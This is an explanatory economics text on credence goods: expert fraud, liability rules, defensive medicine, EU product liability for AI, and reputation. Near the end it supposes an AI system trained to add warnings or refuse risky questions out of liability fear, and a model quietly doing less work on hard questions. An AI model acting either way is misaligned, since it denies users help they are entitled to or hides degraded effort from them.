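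Economists often repeat that estimate, but they didn't measure it themselves. Kerschbamer and Sutter cite a 1998 paper by Thomas Hubbard on vehicle inspections. Dulleck and colleagues trace it to two papers by Asher Wolinsky, from 1993 and 1995, which refer to a survey by the US Department of Transportation. The survey is therefore more than 30 years old, and these citations don't explain how the department decided which repairs were unnecessary, so it is weak evidence about garages today.

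Other audits have produced very different rates. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a German study of 134 garages in which only 4.5% charged for a repair they hadn't done. At the other extreme, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report an audit in which life insurance agents in India recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time. The rate depends so much on the market and the test case that no single figure describes all expert sellers.

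### Do informed buyers get better treatment?

If sellers exploit ignorance, buyers who know more should receive less unnecessary treatment. A Swiss study, which Dulleck and colleagues cite by way of Emons, found that ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors and their families may have avoided unnecessary surgery because they knew more, but they may also have been healthier, or more reluctant to have operations that would have helped them.

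Audits can isolate the effect of a patient's knowledge because the same kind of patient can appear informed on one visit and uninformed on another. Gottschalk and colleagues describe a study in China in which test patients complained of flu-like symptoms to doctors who earned commissions on drugs. The doctors prescribed antibiotics on 64% of ordinary visits, but on only 39% of visits when the patient showed that he knew about inappropriate antibiotic use.

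The Swiss dentists were harder to influence. On some visits, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists offer diagnoses and was waiting for the result. This did not significantly change the rate of unnecessary recommendations. General knowledge helps a buyer only if it applies to his case. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that the advice on antibiotics applies to anyone with flu, whereas the need for a filling depends on the particular tooth.

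### The 2011 laboratory experiment

In a laboratory, researchers can tell the seller what the buyer needs, which rules out honest error when the seller provides the wrong remedy. Dulleck and colleagues did this in a 2011 experiment in which 936 students played buyers and sellers for real money. It used the numbers from the earlier pricing example (a solved problem is worth 10, and the remedies cost 2 and 6), and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

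Participants played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round, each seller posted two prices and each buyer decided whether to trade. If a buyer traded, the seller learned what the buyer needed, chose a remedy and charged one of the posted prices. The buyer then saw how many points he had earned.

The researchers switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on or off, which gave 16 conditions. With reputation, a buyer could recognise sellers he had dealt with before, though he couldn't see how they had treated other buyers. With competition, he could choose among all four sellers instead of being paired with one at random.

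| Safeguard | Market | Trade | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Basic | 45% | 18% | 53% | 6% | 88% |
| Neither | Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 6% | 62% |
| Neither | Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 8% | 79% |
| Neither | Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% | 10% | 62% |
| Liability | Basic | 82% | 84% | – | 3% | 75% |
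| Liability | Reputation | 76% | 72% | – | 8% | 70% |
| Liability | Competition | 99% | 92% | – | 6% | 70% |
| Liability | Reputation and competition | 98% | 96% | – | 13% | 66% |
| Verifiability | Basic | 50% | 16% | 60% | 5% | – |
| Verifiability | Reputation | 60% | 30% | 38% | 12% | – |
| Verifiability | Competition | 88% | 34% | 53% | 13% | – |
| Verifiability | Reputation and competition | 93% | 46% | 36% | 19% | – |
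| Both | Basic | 82% | 81% | – | 3% | – |
| Both | Reputation | 76% | 71% | – | 7% | – |
| Both | Competition | 98% | 88% | – | 12% | – |
| Both | Reputation and competition | 99% | 93% | – | 9% | – |

Trade is the share of buyers who chose to trade. Efficiency is how much buyers and sellers gained compared with not trading, as a share of the most they could have gained. The undertreatment rate covers buyers with major problems, and the other two fraud rates cover buyers with minor ones. A dash means the rules made that fraud impossible.

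Theory predicted no trade in a market without safeguards, and full efficiency with either liability or verifiability. Without safeguards, efficiency was actually 18%. Liability raised it to 84%, close to the prediction, but with verifiability alone it was only 16%.

Without liability, buyers in the basic market earned about 1 point per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out. They learned this slowly. After a successful treatment, 57% traded again in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment. Buyers with minor problems had no failed treatments to learn from. Liability protected buyers, but they paid an average of 7.8 points with it, compared with 7.1 without any safeguard.

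Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more buyers, but it didn't make the unprotected market more efficient. Undertreatment there was 73% with competition and 53% without. Kerschbamer and Sutter call this increase statistically significant, although the original paper doesn't mark it as significant. Reputation reduced overcharging in the unprotected market from 88% to 62% but didn't reduce undertreatment.

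### Why verifiability did so little

Verifiability is supposed to work because sellers post equal markups, but in the experiment they did so only about 4% of the time. They most often posted prices of 6 for the cheap remedy and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because an honest seller and her buyer each gain 4 when the problem is minor and 2 when it is major. But the seller can earn 4 instead of 2 by giving the cheap remedy to a buyer who needs the expensive one. About 95% of the price lists in the verifiability condition rewarded undertreatment in this way.

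Equal markups didn't guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 whichever remedy she supplies. A buyer with a minor problem gains 6 if she treats him correctly, but only 2 if she sells him the expensive remedy. A seller who dislikes earning less than her customer can therefore make their gains equal by overtreating him. Sellers overtreated 38% of the buyers with minor problems at these prices, but that figure rests on very few sales because sellers posted these prices only 17 times out of 704.

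Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, tested whether sellers' feelings about their buyers' earnings could explain these results. They ran a new experiment with fixed prices and inferred each seller's attitude from the remedies she chose. A seller who gives up profit to cure a buyer, for example, must value his gain. A seller who harms a buyer when honesty would cost her nothing either wants him to earn less or dislikes earning less than he does.

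Fewer than a quarter of participants behaved as the standard theory assumes, putting their own profit first and helping the buyer when it cost them nothing. The choices of a large majority were consistent with either wanting to increase the total gain or disliking unequal earnings. A minority were spiteful or competitive.

This mixture helps to explain why the market without safeguards did better than predicted. The theory assumed that every seller would undertreat and overcharge, so sellers who cared about their customers could only improve on the prediction. In the 2011 experiment, 27% of sellers in this market supplied the right remedy throughout the 16 rounds. Self-interest alone would have produced no such sellers, though some of them may have had few chances to cheat, since fewer than half of the encounters led to a sale.

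With verifiability and equal markups, the theory predicts perfect treatment, so kind sellers can't improve on it, but hostile ones can make it worse. Sellers' attitudes matter less under liability, because a seller who can overcharge has no reason to overtreat, and overtreating wouldn't leave the buyer any worse off.

Dulleck and colleagues also suggest that buyers react more strongly to undertreatment than to the other frauds because they can see it and it leaves them with a loss. Liability prevents undertreatment, which may be why so many more buyers traded.

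### From the laboratory to real markets

Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a later experiment that compared 96 car mechanics with 140 students in the seller's role. Liability again raised efficiency, and verifiability again made no noticeable difference. The mechanics overtreated more than the students at first, but the gap shrank as they played more rounds.

Undertreatment was the main problem in the laboratory, whereas studies of medicine usually find overtreatment. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this difference partly to who sets the prices. Their sellers chose prices that rewarded the cheap remedy, while doctors often work with fees set by others, which may reward the expensive one. Patients with insurance also have less reason to object to unnecessary treatment. Doctors can't always be sure of the diagnosis, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to overtreat.

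*Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of uncertain diagnosis with 576 participants. Sellers received a diagnosis that was either always right or right 70% of the time. 40% of problems were major. The cheap remedy cost sellers 20 and the expensive one 60, and a seller who gave the cheap remedy for a major problem had to pay the buyer 50 in compensation.

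Suppose the seller earns a markup of 40 on either remedy and a 70% accurate diagnosis indicates a minor problem. The problem still has a 22% chance of being major, so supplying the cheap remedy costs her an average of 11 in compensation, and she earns more by supplying the expensive one. The same is true for every customer, so a seller who cares only about profit always supplies the expensive remedy, although following the diagnosis would be slightly better for buyers and sellers together.

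As the model predicted, when the diagnosis was unreliable, sellers chose the efficient treatment less often and buyers were less willing to trade. Insurance also made efficient treatment less common, but it increased the total gains from trade because insured buyers traded more often.

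## Liability and warranties

In the 2011 experiment, the rules made it impossible for sellers under liability to undertreat anyone. At a real garage, a court or a warranty can only make the mechanic pay after a bad repair, so she has a financial reason to do the job properly only if she expects a failure to cost her more than the shortcut saves.

### From a failed repair to a payment

Before the mechanic pays for a bad repair, the customer has to notice that his problem persists and work out that her repair is to blame, not bad luck, his own driving or a new fault. He then has to convince someone who can make her pay, perhaps the garage's manager if he has a warranty or a judge if he doesn't. She also has to have the money. The customer can usually see that the car won't start, but he may need a second mechanic to tell him why, and the judge will need one too.

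In the earlier pricing example, a solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and the expensive remedy costs the seller 4 more than the cheap one. If she charges a flat price, she saves 4 by undertreating a customer with a major problem. Suppose 80% of these undertreated customers notice the failure in time, half of those trace it to her, and half of those win their case. She then pays damages in 20% of cases (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the court awards each winner the 10 he lost, undertreatment costs her 2 on average, so it is still profitable. Damages would have to exceed 20 to deter her. If everything she owns is worth 15, no award can deter her, because she would lose at most 3 on average.

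Real systems can weaken the link further. Currie and MacLeod (2006) explain in *First Do No Harm?* that American insurers set a doctor's malpractice premium by her specialty and region, not by her own record. Claims also rarely exceed her coverage, so a mistake costs her little money directly. She still loses time, peace of mind and reputation. Her reputation suffers because a national database records every settlement paid on her behalf, and hospitals can search it. On average, the settlement comes six years after the injury.

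### Warranties, negligence and strict liability

The law has several ways of making a seller pay, and they differ in what the buyer has to prove.

| Rule | What the buyer must show | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The repair failed within the agreed period | Usually the buyer himself |
| Negligence | The seller took less care than a competent colleague would have, and this harmed him | Other experts |
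| Strict product liability | The product was defective, and the defect harmed him | Experts on the product |

In the credence-goods model, the rule that the seller must solve the problem is closest to a warranty. Warranties suit washing machines because the owner only has to show that the machine doesn't run. Doctors and lawyers seldom guarantee a result, since a patient can die or a client can lose a case despite excellent work.

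Patients usually have to rely on negligence law instead. Currie and MacLeod describe the American version, in which a doctor is liable only if her care falls below the standard of her professional community. A patient can't know that standard, so other doctors have to tell the court what a competent colleague would have done. Negligence law therefore works only where independent experts understand the case about as well as the defendant does. It also offers little protection against bad habits the whole profession shares.

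Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if she did everything a careful manufacturer would do. The victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

### Bad luck, careless owners and closed garages

If sellers must pay whenever a remedy fails, honest sellers also pay for failures caused by bad luck. Suppose the right remedy fails one time in ten and the seller owes 10 each time. That adds 1 to her average cost, and she will raise her price to cover it, so the customer is in effect buying insurance along with the remedy. She also has a reason to turn away customers whose problems look hard to fix. Under negligence law, a careful seller does not have to pay when a remedy fails, provided the court can tell that the cause was bad luck rather than careless work.

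Like a flat repair price, a long engine warranty gives the owner less reason to do the maintenance. The manufacturer can require proof of regular servicing, but the two sides may then argue over whether neglect or a bad engine caused the breakdown. A warranty also protects the owner only if the company can honor it. A garage that expects to close within a year can promise ten years of free repairs without doing better work today.

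None of these rules does much to prevent overtreatment. Liability can even encourage it when the diagnosis is uncertain, as in the earlier example of a diagnosis that was right 70% of the time.

### Defensive medicine in military hospitals

Defensive medicine is care that doctors provide mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* distinguishes "assurance" behaviour, such as ordering extra tests, from "avoidance", such as refusing high-risk patients.

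Defensive medicine is hard to measure because there are few places where some patients can sue and similar patients can't. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found one in the US Military Health System. During the period they studied, active-duty soldiers could sue for malpractice over treatment at a civilian hospital, but not over treatment by military doctors at a base hospital. Their families and military retirees could sue in either place.

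Civilian hospitals might treat everyone more intensively, so Frakes and Gruber compared the gap between base and civilian care for soldiers with the same gap for patients who could always sue. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which pushed soldiers from hospitals where they could not sue into ones where they could. *Online Appendix* lists 15 closures. A closure made local patients about 23% less likely to receive inpatient care at any military hospital.

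*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports results from data on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care by both methods, and 22% less diagnostic testing. Their death and readmission rates showed no sign that they were worse off. If the extra tests given to patients who could sue did no good, they were overtreatment in the credence-goods sense.

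Frakes and Gruber call this evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests, and soldiers are healthier than the general population. Fewer than one patient in 200 died within 90 days of admission, so death rates may be a poor measure of the harm from a missed diagnosis, which can appear years later. In *Public and Private Options in Practice*, a later study of childbirth in the same system, Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023) found that care off base was slightly more intensive and had notably better outcomes. Civilian and military hospitals differ in many ways besides the risk of a lawsuit, so this doesn't show that liability improved care, but it is a reason not to assume that more intensive care is wasteful.

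### Why weaker liability can mean more operations

Currie and MacLeod found that only some kinds of protection from lawsuits lead doctors to do less in childbirth. If fear of lawsuits makes doctors do too much, we would expect any such protection to have this effect. They studied American birth records from 1989 to 2001, when 25 states changed their liability laws, and compared births in the same counties under different laws.

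Some states capped compensation for pain and suffering, which raised the rates of caesarean sections by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%. Other states limited "joint and several liability", under which a patient could collect all the damages from any defendant who was partly to blame, typically a wealthy hospital. After the reform, the patient could do this only if that defendant was at least half responsible. Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors then had to answer for more of their own mistakes. Caesareans fell by 7% and preventable complications by 13%.

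Their explanation starts from the fact that a caesarean earned a doctor roughly twice the fee for a normal delivery and often took less of her time, though it carries its own risks. As an invented example, suppose that in a borderline case the operation earns her $800 more but has a 2% chance of a mistake she could be sued for, compared with 1% for a normal delivery. If a mistake costs her $100,000, the additional risk has an expected cost of $1,000, so she doesn't operate. If a cap halves the cost of a mistake, the expected cost falls to $500, and she operates. If the normal delivery were the riskier choice, the cap would make her more likely to choose it instead.

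This reasoning also fits the military study. A scan seldom leads to a lawsuit but a missed diagnosis may, so doctors who fear lawsuits order more scans. Liability moves sellers towards whichever option is less likely to get them sued, which can mean more treatment or less.

The reforms had no effect on complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as breech births, which supports the view that they worked by changing doctors' behaviour. They also had no effect on a standard score of newborn health. The result for caps is less certain than the result for joint liability. States often adopted the two reforms together, and the estimated effect of caps changes when the analysis leaves out the other reforms. In addition, most states that have caps adopted them in the mid-1980s, before these birth records begin.

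Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no association between bad birth outcomes and either liability reforms or insurance premiums. They suggest that liability may make obstetricians more cautious than is socially worthwhile. Premiums are a poor measure of the pressure liability puts on a doctor if they don't depend on her record, but the finding on reforms is harder to reconcile with Currie and MacLeod's findings on complications.

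### Europe's new rules for AI products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends strict liability to AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a substantial update brings them under the new ones. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's AI system under its own brand can also be liable.

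A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), courts should consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Much remains open. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* points out, for example, that German courts will have to work out when a software error is serious enough to justify compensation.

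Member states had until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its legislation, and ten other countries had published drafts. Germany published its final act on 27 October. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment for software and AI that month, and its final report is due in late 2027.

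### Advice that only costs money

The Directive lets people claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. It doesn't cover money lost through bad advice. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives the example of a language model's faulty career tip, which falls outside German product liability.

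These rules therefore don't cover most of what people ask AI systems for advice about. If a system gives the tenant in the earlier example a bad plan and he loses his deposit, he has no claim under the Directive. Someone injured by a dangerous drug dose that a system recommended may have a claim. But a court might have to decide whether the defect lay in the AI system, which is a product, or only in the text it produced, because information such as the content of an e-book doesn't count as a product.

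Someone who has lost only money must rely on national law and on their contract, which the company usually writes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's clients bear the losses its AI agent causes. The bank has in effect declined to offer a warranty, which would have given it a direct stake in the agent's accuracy.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which many expected to fill the gaps in ordinary liability law, but withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes what remains as a complex case-by-case analysis of whether the AI malfunctioned and who should be held responsible.

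The withdrawal is still disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while centre-right members said Europe needed less regulation. One Green member wanted the law to cover testing and development as well. A model that causes harm during a test may not yet be a product on the market, and recent incidents have drawn more attention to this gap. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a growing debate over who is responsible when AI agents do damage before their commercial release.

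### Proving that an AI answer was wrong

A negligence case needs a witness who can say what a competent expert would have done. If an AI system is more capable than any human in its field, there may be no such witness. Its answer might differ from the usual professional advice because it is wrong or because it is better, and a bad outcome won't show which, since good advice sometimes turns out badly.

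Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but still has to prove the defect and the causal link. The Directive makes this easier by letting a court order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claim is likely to be right. DataGuidance notes that a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty.

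Under the German version, a company ordered to disclose evidence may even have to create documents by compiling information it already holds, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Suppliers and other outsiders may have to disclose evidence too, but their refusal doesn't trigger the presumption. At a parliamentary hearing covered in Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner predicted that companies would often show their evidence before a trial, to discourage people with hopeless claims from suing.

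These rules help a person who already suspects that something went wrong. To obtain disclosure, he must present enough facts to make his claim plausible. A user who does somewhat worse because he followed mediocre advice has no such facts, since he never sees how better advice would have turned out. Time limits also make it harder to sue over errors that surface late. A victim has three years to sue after he learns of the harm, and in most cases his right to sue ends after ten years even if he never learns of it. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years.

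The Directive also allows a "development risk" defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For an AI system that outperforms human experts, this could excuse the errors that users are least able to detect. Countries can leave the defence out. Finland's draft does so, while Germany and Sweden proposed to keep it, partly because it makes insurance prices more predictable.

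Making claims easier to prove can also have side effects. In 2002, China shifted the burden of proof in medical cases from patients to providers. According to *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage*, some medical institutions responded with defensive medicine. An AI company under similar pressure might train its system to add warnings, refuse risky questions or send everyone to a doctor. The effect on users' safety would depend on what they do after a refusal.

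### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

The argument for strict liability is especially strong for AI because outsiders can't easily judge whether a developer was careful. The developer knows more about the system than its users do and can change it, so strict liability makes the party best able to reduce harm pay for it. The Directive's preamble, reproduced by Lexaris, describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, the Green member who wanted liability to cover testing, drew a comparison with a phone charger that explodes, for which the manufacturer pays.

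Strict liability does little to deter harm or compensate victims if the developer can't pay. A company with assets of €10 million that risks causing €1 billion of damage has only €10 million to lose, and its victims would recover at most 1% of their losses. Compulsory insurance would address this by making the company pay for the risk in advance. The premium would encourage safety only if it rose with the danger of that company's own systems. Currie and MacLeod found no such link between American doctors' premiums and their individual risk. An insurer also needs a record of past losses to set such a premium, and there is little for new AI systems.

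AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns that Germany's new product liability law may leave gaps in businesses' insurance, and advises brokers to check their clients' policies before the law takes effect. At the German hearing, the national consumer federation suggested a compensation fund, financed without public money, if future incidents showed a need for one. Such a fund would pay victims even if the developer had gone bankrupt. But if every developer contributed the same amount, careful developers would subsidise reckless ones.

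The main objection is that strict liability would make useful products more expensive or keep them off the market. A representative of the German chambers of industry and commerce said at the hearing that the government's bill could raise prices and put Germany at a disadvantage within the EU. Accident victims already bear part of that cost, and liability transfers it to the manufacturer. But legal fees, disclosure and defensive precautions are additional costs, and small developers may find them hardest to bear. A developer also receives only part of the value its users get from good advice, so if it had to pay for all the harm from bad advice, it might withdraw a service that did more good than harm.

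## Reputation, ratings and repeat custom

A cheated customer who can't win in court can still take his next repair elsewhere on suspicion alone. If he warns his friends or writes a bad review, the garage may lose other customers too.

### When future custom outweighs today's gain

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, are a standard reference for the idea that a seller keeps her word to protect her future sales. Let G be the extra profit from cheating a customer today, π her average profit on an honest visit, and q the chance that he notices and leaves. Let δ be the chance that a satisfied customer comes back after each visit. She can then expect δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), more visits from him. Cheating doesn't pay if

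G ≤ q × π × δ/(1 − δ)

The garage in the first example earned 50 on an honest cheap repair and 100 on an honest expensive one. If half of all faults are major, its average profit per honest visit, π, is 75. If δ is 0.8, a satisfied customer makes four more visits on average, worth 300 to the garage. Suppose the mechanic gives a customer with a major fault the cheap repair and bills him for the expensive one. She earns 350 instead of 100, so her gain from cheating, G, is 250. If he is certain to notice when the car breaks down again, she loses future business worth 300, which is more than she gained. If there is only a 50% chance that he notices and blames her, she loses 150 on average, which is less than she gained.

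Reviews can make cheating unprofitable again. If the customer's bad review also drives away two customers like him, the garage's average loss rises from 150 to 450. But customers can only report what they notice. A customer who is overtreated for a minor fault drives home in a working car and may well leave five stars. Overtreating him earns the garage only 50 extra, but no amount of future custom will prevent it if q is zero.

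Future custom also has to be profitable. If competition pushes markups to zero, π is zero and the seller loses no profit when a customer leaves. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment by Mimra and colleagues in which sellers undertreated and overcharged more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed. Lower prices made a good reputation less valuable, and buyers were more willing to return to a seller who had undertreated them.

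Sellers seem to know what their customers can observe. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Schneider's explanation is that mechanics lowered only the diagnosis fee for a likely regular because customers can observe the fee more easily than the quality of the advice. The 2011 experiment fits this theory less well, since reputation didn't reduce undertreatment even though buyers could detect it.

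Customers may also reward the wrong thing. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examines vehicle emission inspections in California, where motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand also responded to a firm's failure rate across all its customers. This gives inspectors a strong incentive not to invent faults, but it also rewards them for passing dirty cars, because the driver wants the certificate and other people breathe most of the fumes.

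### How an honest mechanic can lose all her customers

Concern for reputation can even make an honest seller behave worse. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) present a model in which this concern eliminates all gains from trade. Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Reputation in Markets* (2024), explain the argument.

A mechanic serves a series of customers who each come once. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what her customers want, while a bad one replaces every engine. Customers can see which repairs she has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

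Suppose the customer gains 10 from the right repair and loses 15 from the wrong one. A bad mechanic is right half the time, so he loses 2.5 on average by visiting her. If good mechanics are honest, a customer will take the risk as long as the chance that the mechanic is bad is at most 80%.

Suppose customers start out thinking there is only a 1% chance that a mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines she sees and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After eight replacements in a row, the chance has risen to 72%. A ninth would raise it to 84%, and nobody would hire her again.

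Now suppose a good mechanic has replaced eight worn-out engines in a row, and the ninth car needs a new engine too. If she replaces it, she gains 10 from a job well done but loses all future customers. If she does a tune-up instead, she loses 15 today because she cares about the customer. But the tune-up proves that she isn't the bad kind of mechanic, who never does them, so later customers will trust her. Each of their visits is worth 10 to her, so she prefers the useless tune-up if she expects more than 2.5 such visits.

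The ninth customer can predict that he will get a tune-up whatever is wrong with his car. That is worth −2.5 to him on average, so he stays away. Eight replacements are therefore enough to end her business. After seven, she would have the same reason to give the eighth customer a tune-up whatever his car needs, so he stays away as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, so even the first never comes. She can't restore her reputation, because without customers she has no new repairs to show.

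This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic once they know she is good. Without that assumption, she may get some business, but its value to her and her customers shrinks towards zero as she puts more weight on the future. This is the opposite of the usual result, in which patience makes reputation work better.

### What the argument depends on

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, looked for the conditions that produce this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and when they do, nobody can observe what the seller would have done. Everything she could do to attract them must also carry some risk of making her look bad. Honest repair carries that risk because some cars need new engines, and a mechanic who replaces one can look dishonest.

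Several changes rescue the market:

- Regular customers. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives. A driver who will need many repairs has a reason to risk one visit to learn whether a mechanic is honest.
- Mechanics who are honest whatever it does to their reputation. In the example, customers would always come if at least 20% of mechanics were like this. A few aren't enough. When both kinds are rare, the unconditionally honest must vastly outnumber the bad.
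- A gift. If the mechanic can hand each customer more than 2.5 in cash, a visit is worthwhile even if he gets a pointless tune-up. A good mechanic can give the money with her first repair to show that she isn't the bad kind, and then replace engines freely.
- Full information. If later customers could see what each car needed as well as what it got, honest work could not be mistaken for fraud. Car repair would then no longer be a credence good.

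Reviews that report whether the repair worked don't rescue it. Ely and colleagues show that the problem persists unless this information is perfectly accurate.

Laboratory evidence gives little reason to think the effect is common. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that a 2010 experiment by Grosskopf and Sarin, which tested for both good and bad reputation effects, found generally weaker benefits than theory predicts and almost no harm. Most garages also have regular customers, which the model rules out. The argument is more useful as a warning about sellers whom strangers judge only by a record of what they did, because those sellers may avoid a necessary treatment that would look suspicious.

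### Telling the repair shop what is wrong

A customer who doesn't trust a seller's reputation can try to learn more about his problem. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether this helps. They bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots, as can happen when someone drops a computer. The laptops then showed a black screen and beeped. A website that explains such beeps listed the memory as the most likely cause and the main board as the second most likely.

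The researchers e-mailed repair shops in five German cities between November 2015 and July 2016. Some e-mails gave only the symptoms, while others added a guess at the fault from the website or a price above which the shop should ask before going ahead. Helpers who didn't know what the e-mails said then dropped off the laptops, and 117 shops provided a service.

| What the customer told the shop | Average price |
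|---|---|
| Only the symptoms | €38.21 |
| "I think it's the memory" (correct) | €44.85 |
| Ask me first if it costs over €50 | €47.09 |
| "I think it's the main board" (wrong) | €84.50 |
| Ask me first if it costs over €200 | €86.86 |

One shop that heard the wrong guess charged €450. Without that bill, the average for the wrong guess falls to €67.10, still well above the price for customers who offered no guess. The differences among the first three rows are not statistically significant.

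Honest confusion about the fault doesn't explain the higher prices well. Of 30 shops surveyed later, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 thought a wrong guess by the customer would add little or no time. Shops also claimed unrelated work or parts in 22% of cases after a wrong guess or a high limit, compared with 7% in the other groups. A customer who blames the main board may be showing the shop what kind of bill he would believe.

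The price limits gave little protection. About a third of shops with a €50 limit charged more than that, although the customer always agreed if the shop called to ask. At the high limit, the average bill was far below €200, so most shops weren't charging as much as the customer would allow.

A customer who finds two possible causes of a fault on a website can't tell which is right. On these results, he should keep his guess to himself, because he saves nothing measurable if it is correct and pays much more if it is wrong. But the experiment was too small to detect a modest saving from a correct guess, and it used a simple fault. When a fault is hard to find, a good guess might save the shop time and the customer money. A precise guess might also help more, since a dishonest shop can agree that the memory is at fault and charge for modules it didn't need to replace.

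### Do good reviews identify honest shops?

After the first round, Kerschbamer and colleagues looked up the shops on Yelp and Google and found that the reviews were useful. Shops with more negative reviews charged more, and those with more positive reviews charged less. The badly rated shops also raised their prices most after a wrong guess or a high limit, which suggests that they exploited customers and weren't just expensive. The theory gives little reason to expect useful reviews of credence goods, because overtreated customers are satisfied.

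The researchers had noticed this pattern only afterwards, so they tested it again in Berlin in 2017, with the same fault and all 58 repair shops that had at least three reviews. Every shop repaired the laptop. Shops rated above the median charged €43.48 on average, and those rated below it charged €59.52. The difference was only just statistically significant, but the researchers had predicted it.

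Two assistants sorted about 3,000 reviews by what they mentioned, to find out what customers were rewarding. Complaints about rudeness and failed repairs were the best predictors of a shop's stars, and price mattered less. Customers were judging what they could see. One shop, for example, charged €199 to solder a hairline crack it claimed to have found in the main board. A customer couldn't have known that there was no crack, but could have reported that the staff were polite and the laptop worked.

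The reviews were still informative because shops that treated customers well at the counter also tended to send them smaller bills. Kerschbamer and colleagues point to personality research that links honesty with agreeableness. An honest shop might also earn its good reviews gradually through fair treatment. On eBay, by contrast, sellers with better ratings often charge more for identical products.

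Praise stops being a reliable guide to service when sellers can fake it. Yelp uses software to separate the reviews it recommends from those it considers less reliable. It recommended 23% of the reviews for the Berlin shops. The rest were more enthusiastic, with 76% giving five stars compared with 54% of the recommended ones. Praise in the recommended reviews was associated with lower prices, as before, but praise in the rest was associated with higher prices. Many of those reviews may have been fake, though the study couldn't check them individually.

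Kerschbamer and colleagues cite an online experiment in Britain in which banners warning about fake reviews, with advice on how to avoid being misled, reduced the harm to consumers by 44%.

All of this evidence comes from one easy repair. It shows that ratings can help customers find fair prices when nearly every shop is competent, but not that ratings can identify the better of two surgeons, whose friendliness may reveal little about the quality of their diagnoses.

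### AI developers as repeat sellers

A large AI developer sells to the same subscribers month after month, so it has a lot of future custom to lose. Many of them also use the same model, so if one expert discovers that it does less work than it should on hard questions and publishes examples, subscribers who would never have noticed can leave too. At a garage, q is the chance that a particular customer notices, but for an AI developer it is closer to the chance that anybody notices and is believed.

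A developer with more users also gains more from cutting corners, since a cheaper model saves money on every answer. Size therefore strengthens the developer's incentive to maintain quality mainly by making detection more likely. Having more users does not help detect errors that no user can recognise, and the independent tests that might find some of them depend on experts.

Frequent releases of new AI models may help keep developers careful. Wolitzky describes a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which a firm with a long record of success can relax, because customers put one bad result down to bad luck. The firm keeps making an effort only if customers think it might have changed since they formed their opinion, perhaps under new management. A new AI model gives users a similar reason to wonder whether quality has changed. But if each release had nothing in common with the last,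 users couldn't judge the next one by past performance, and the developer would have no reputation to protect.

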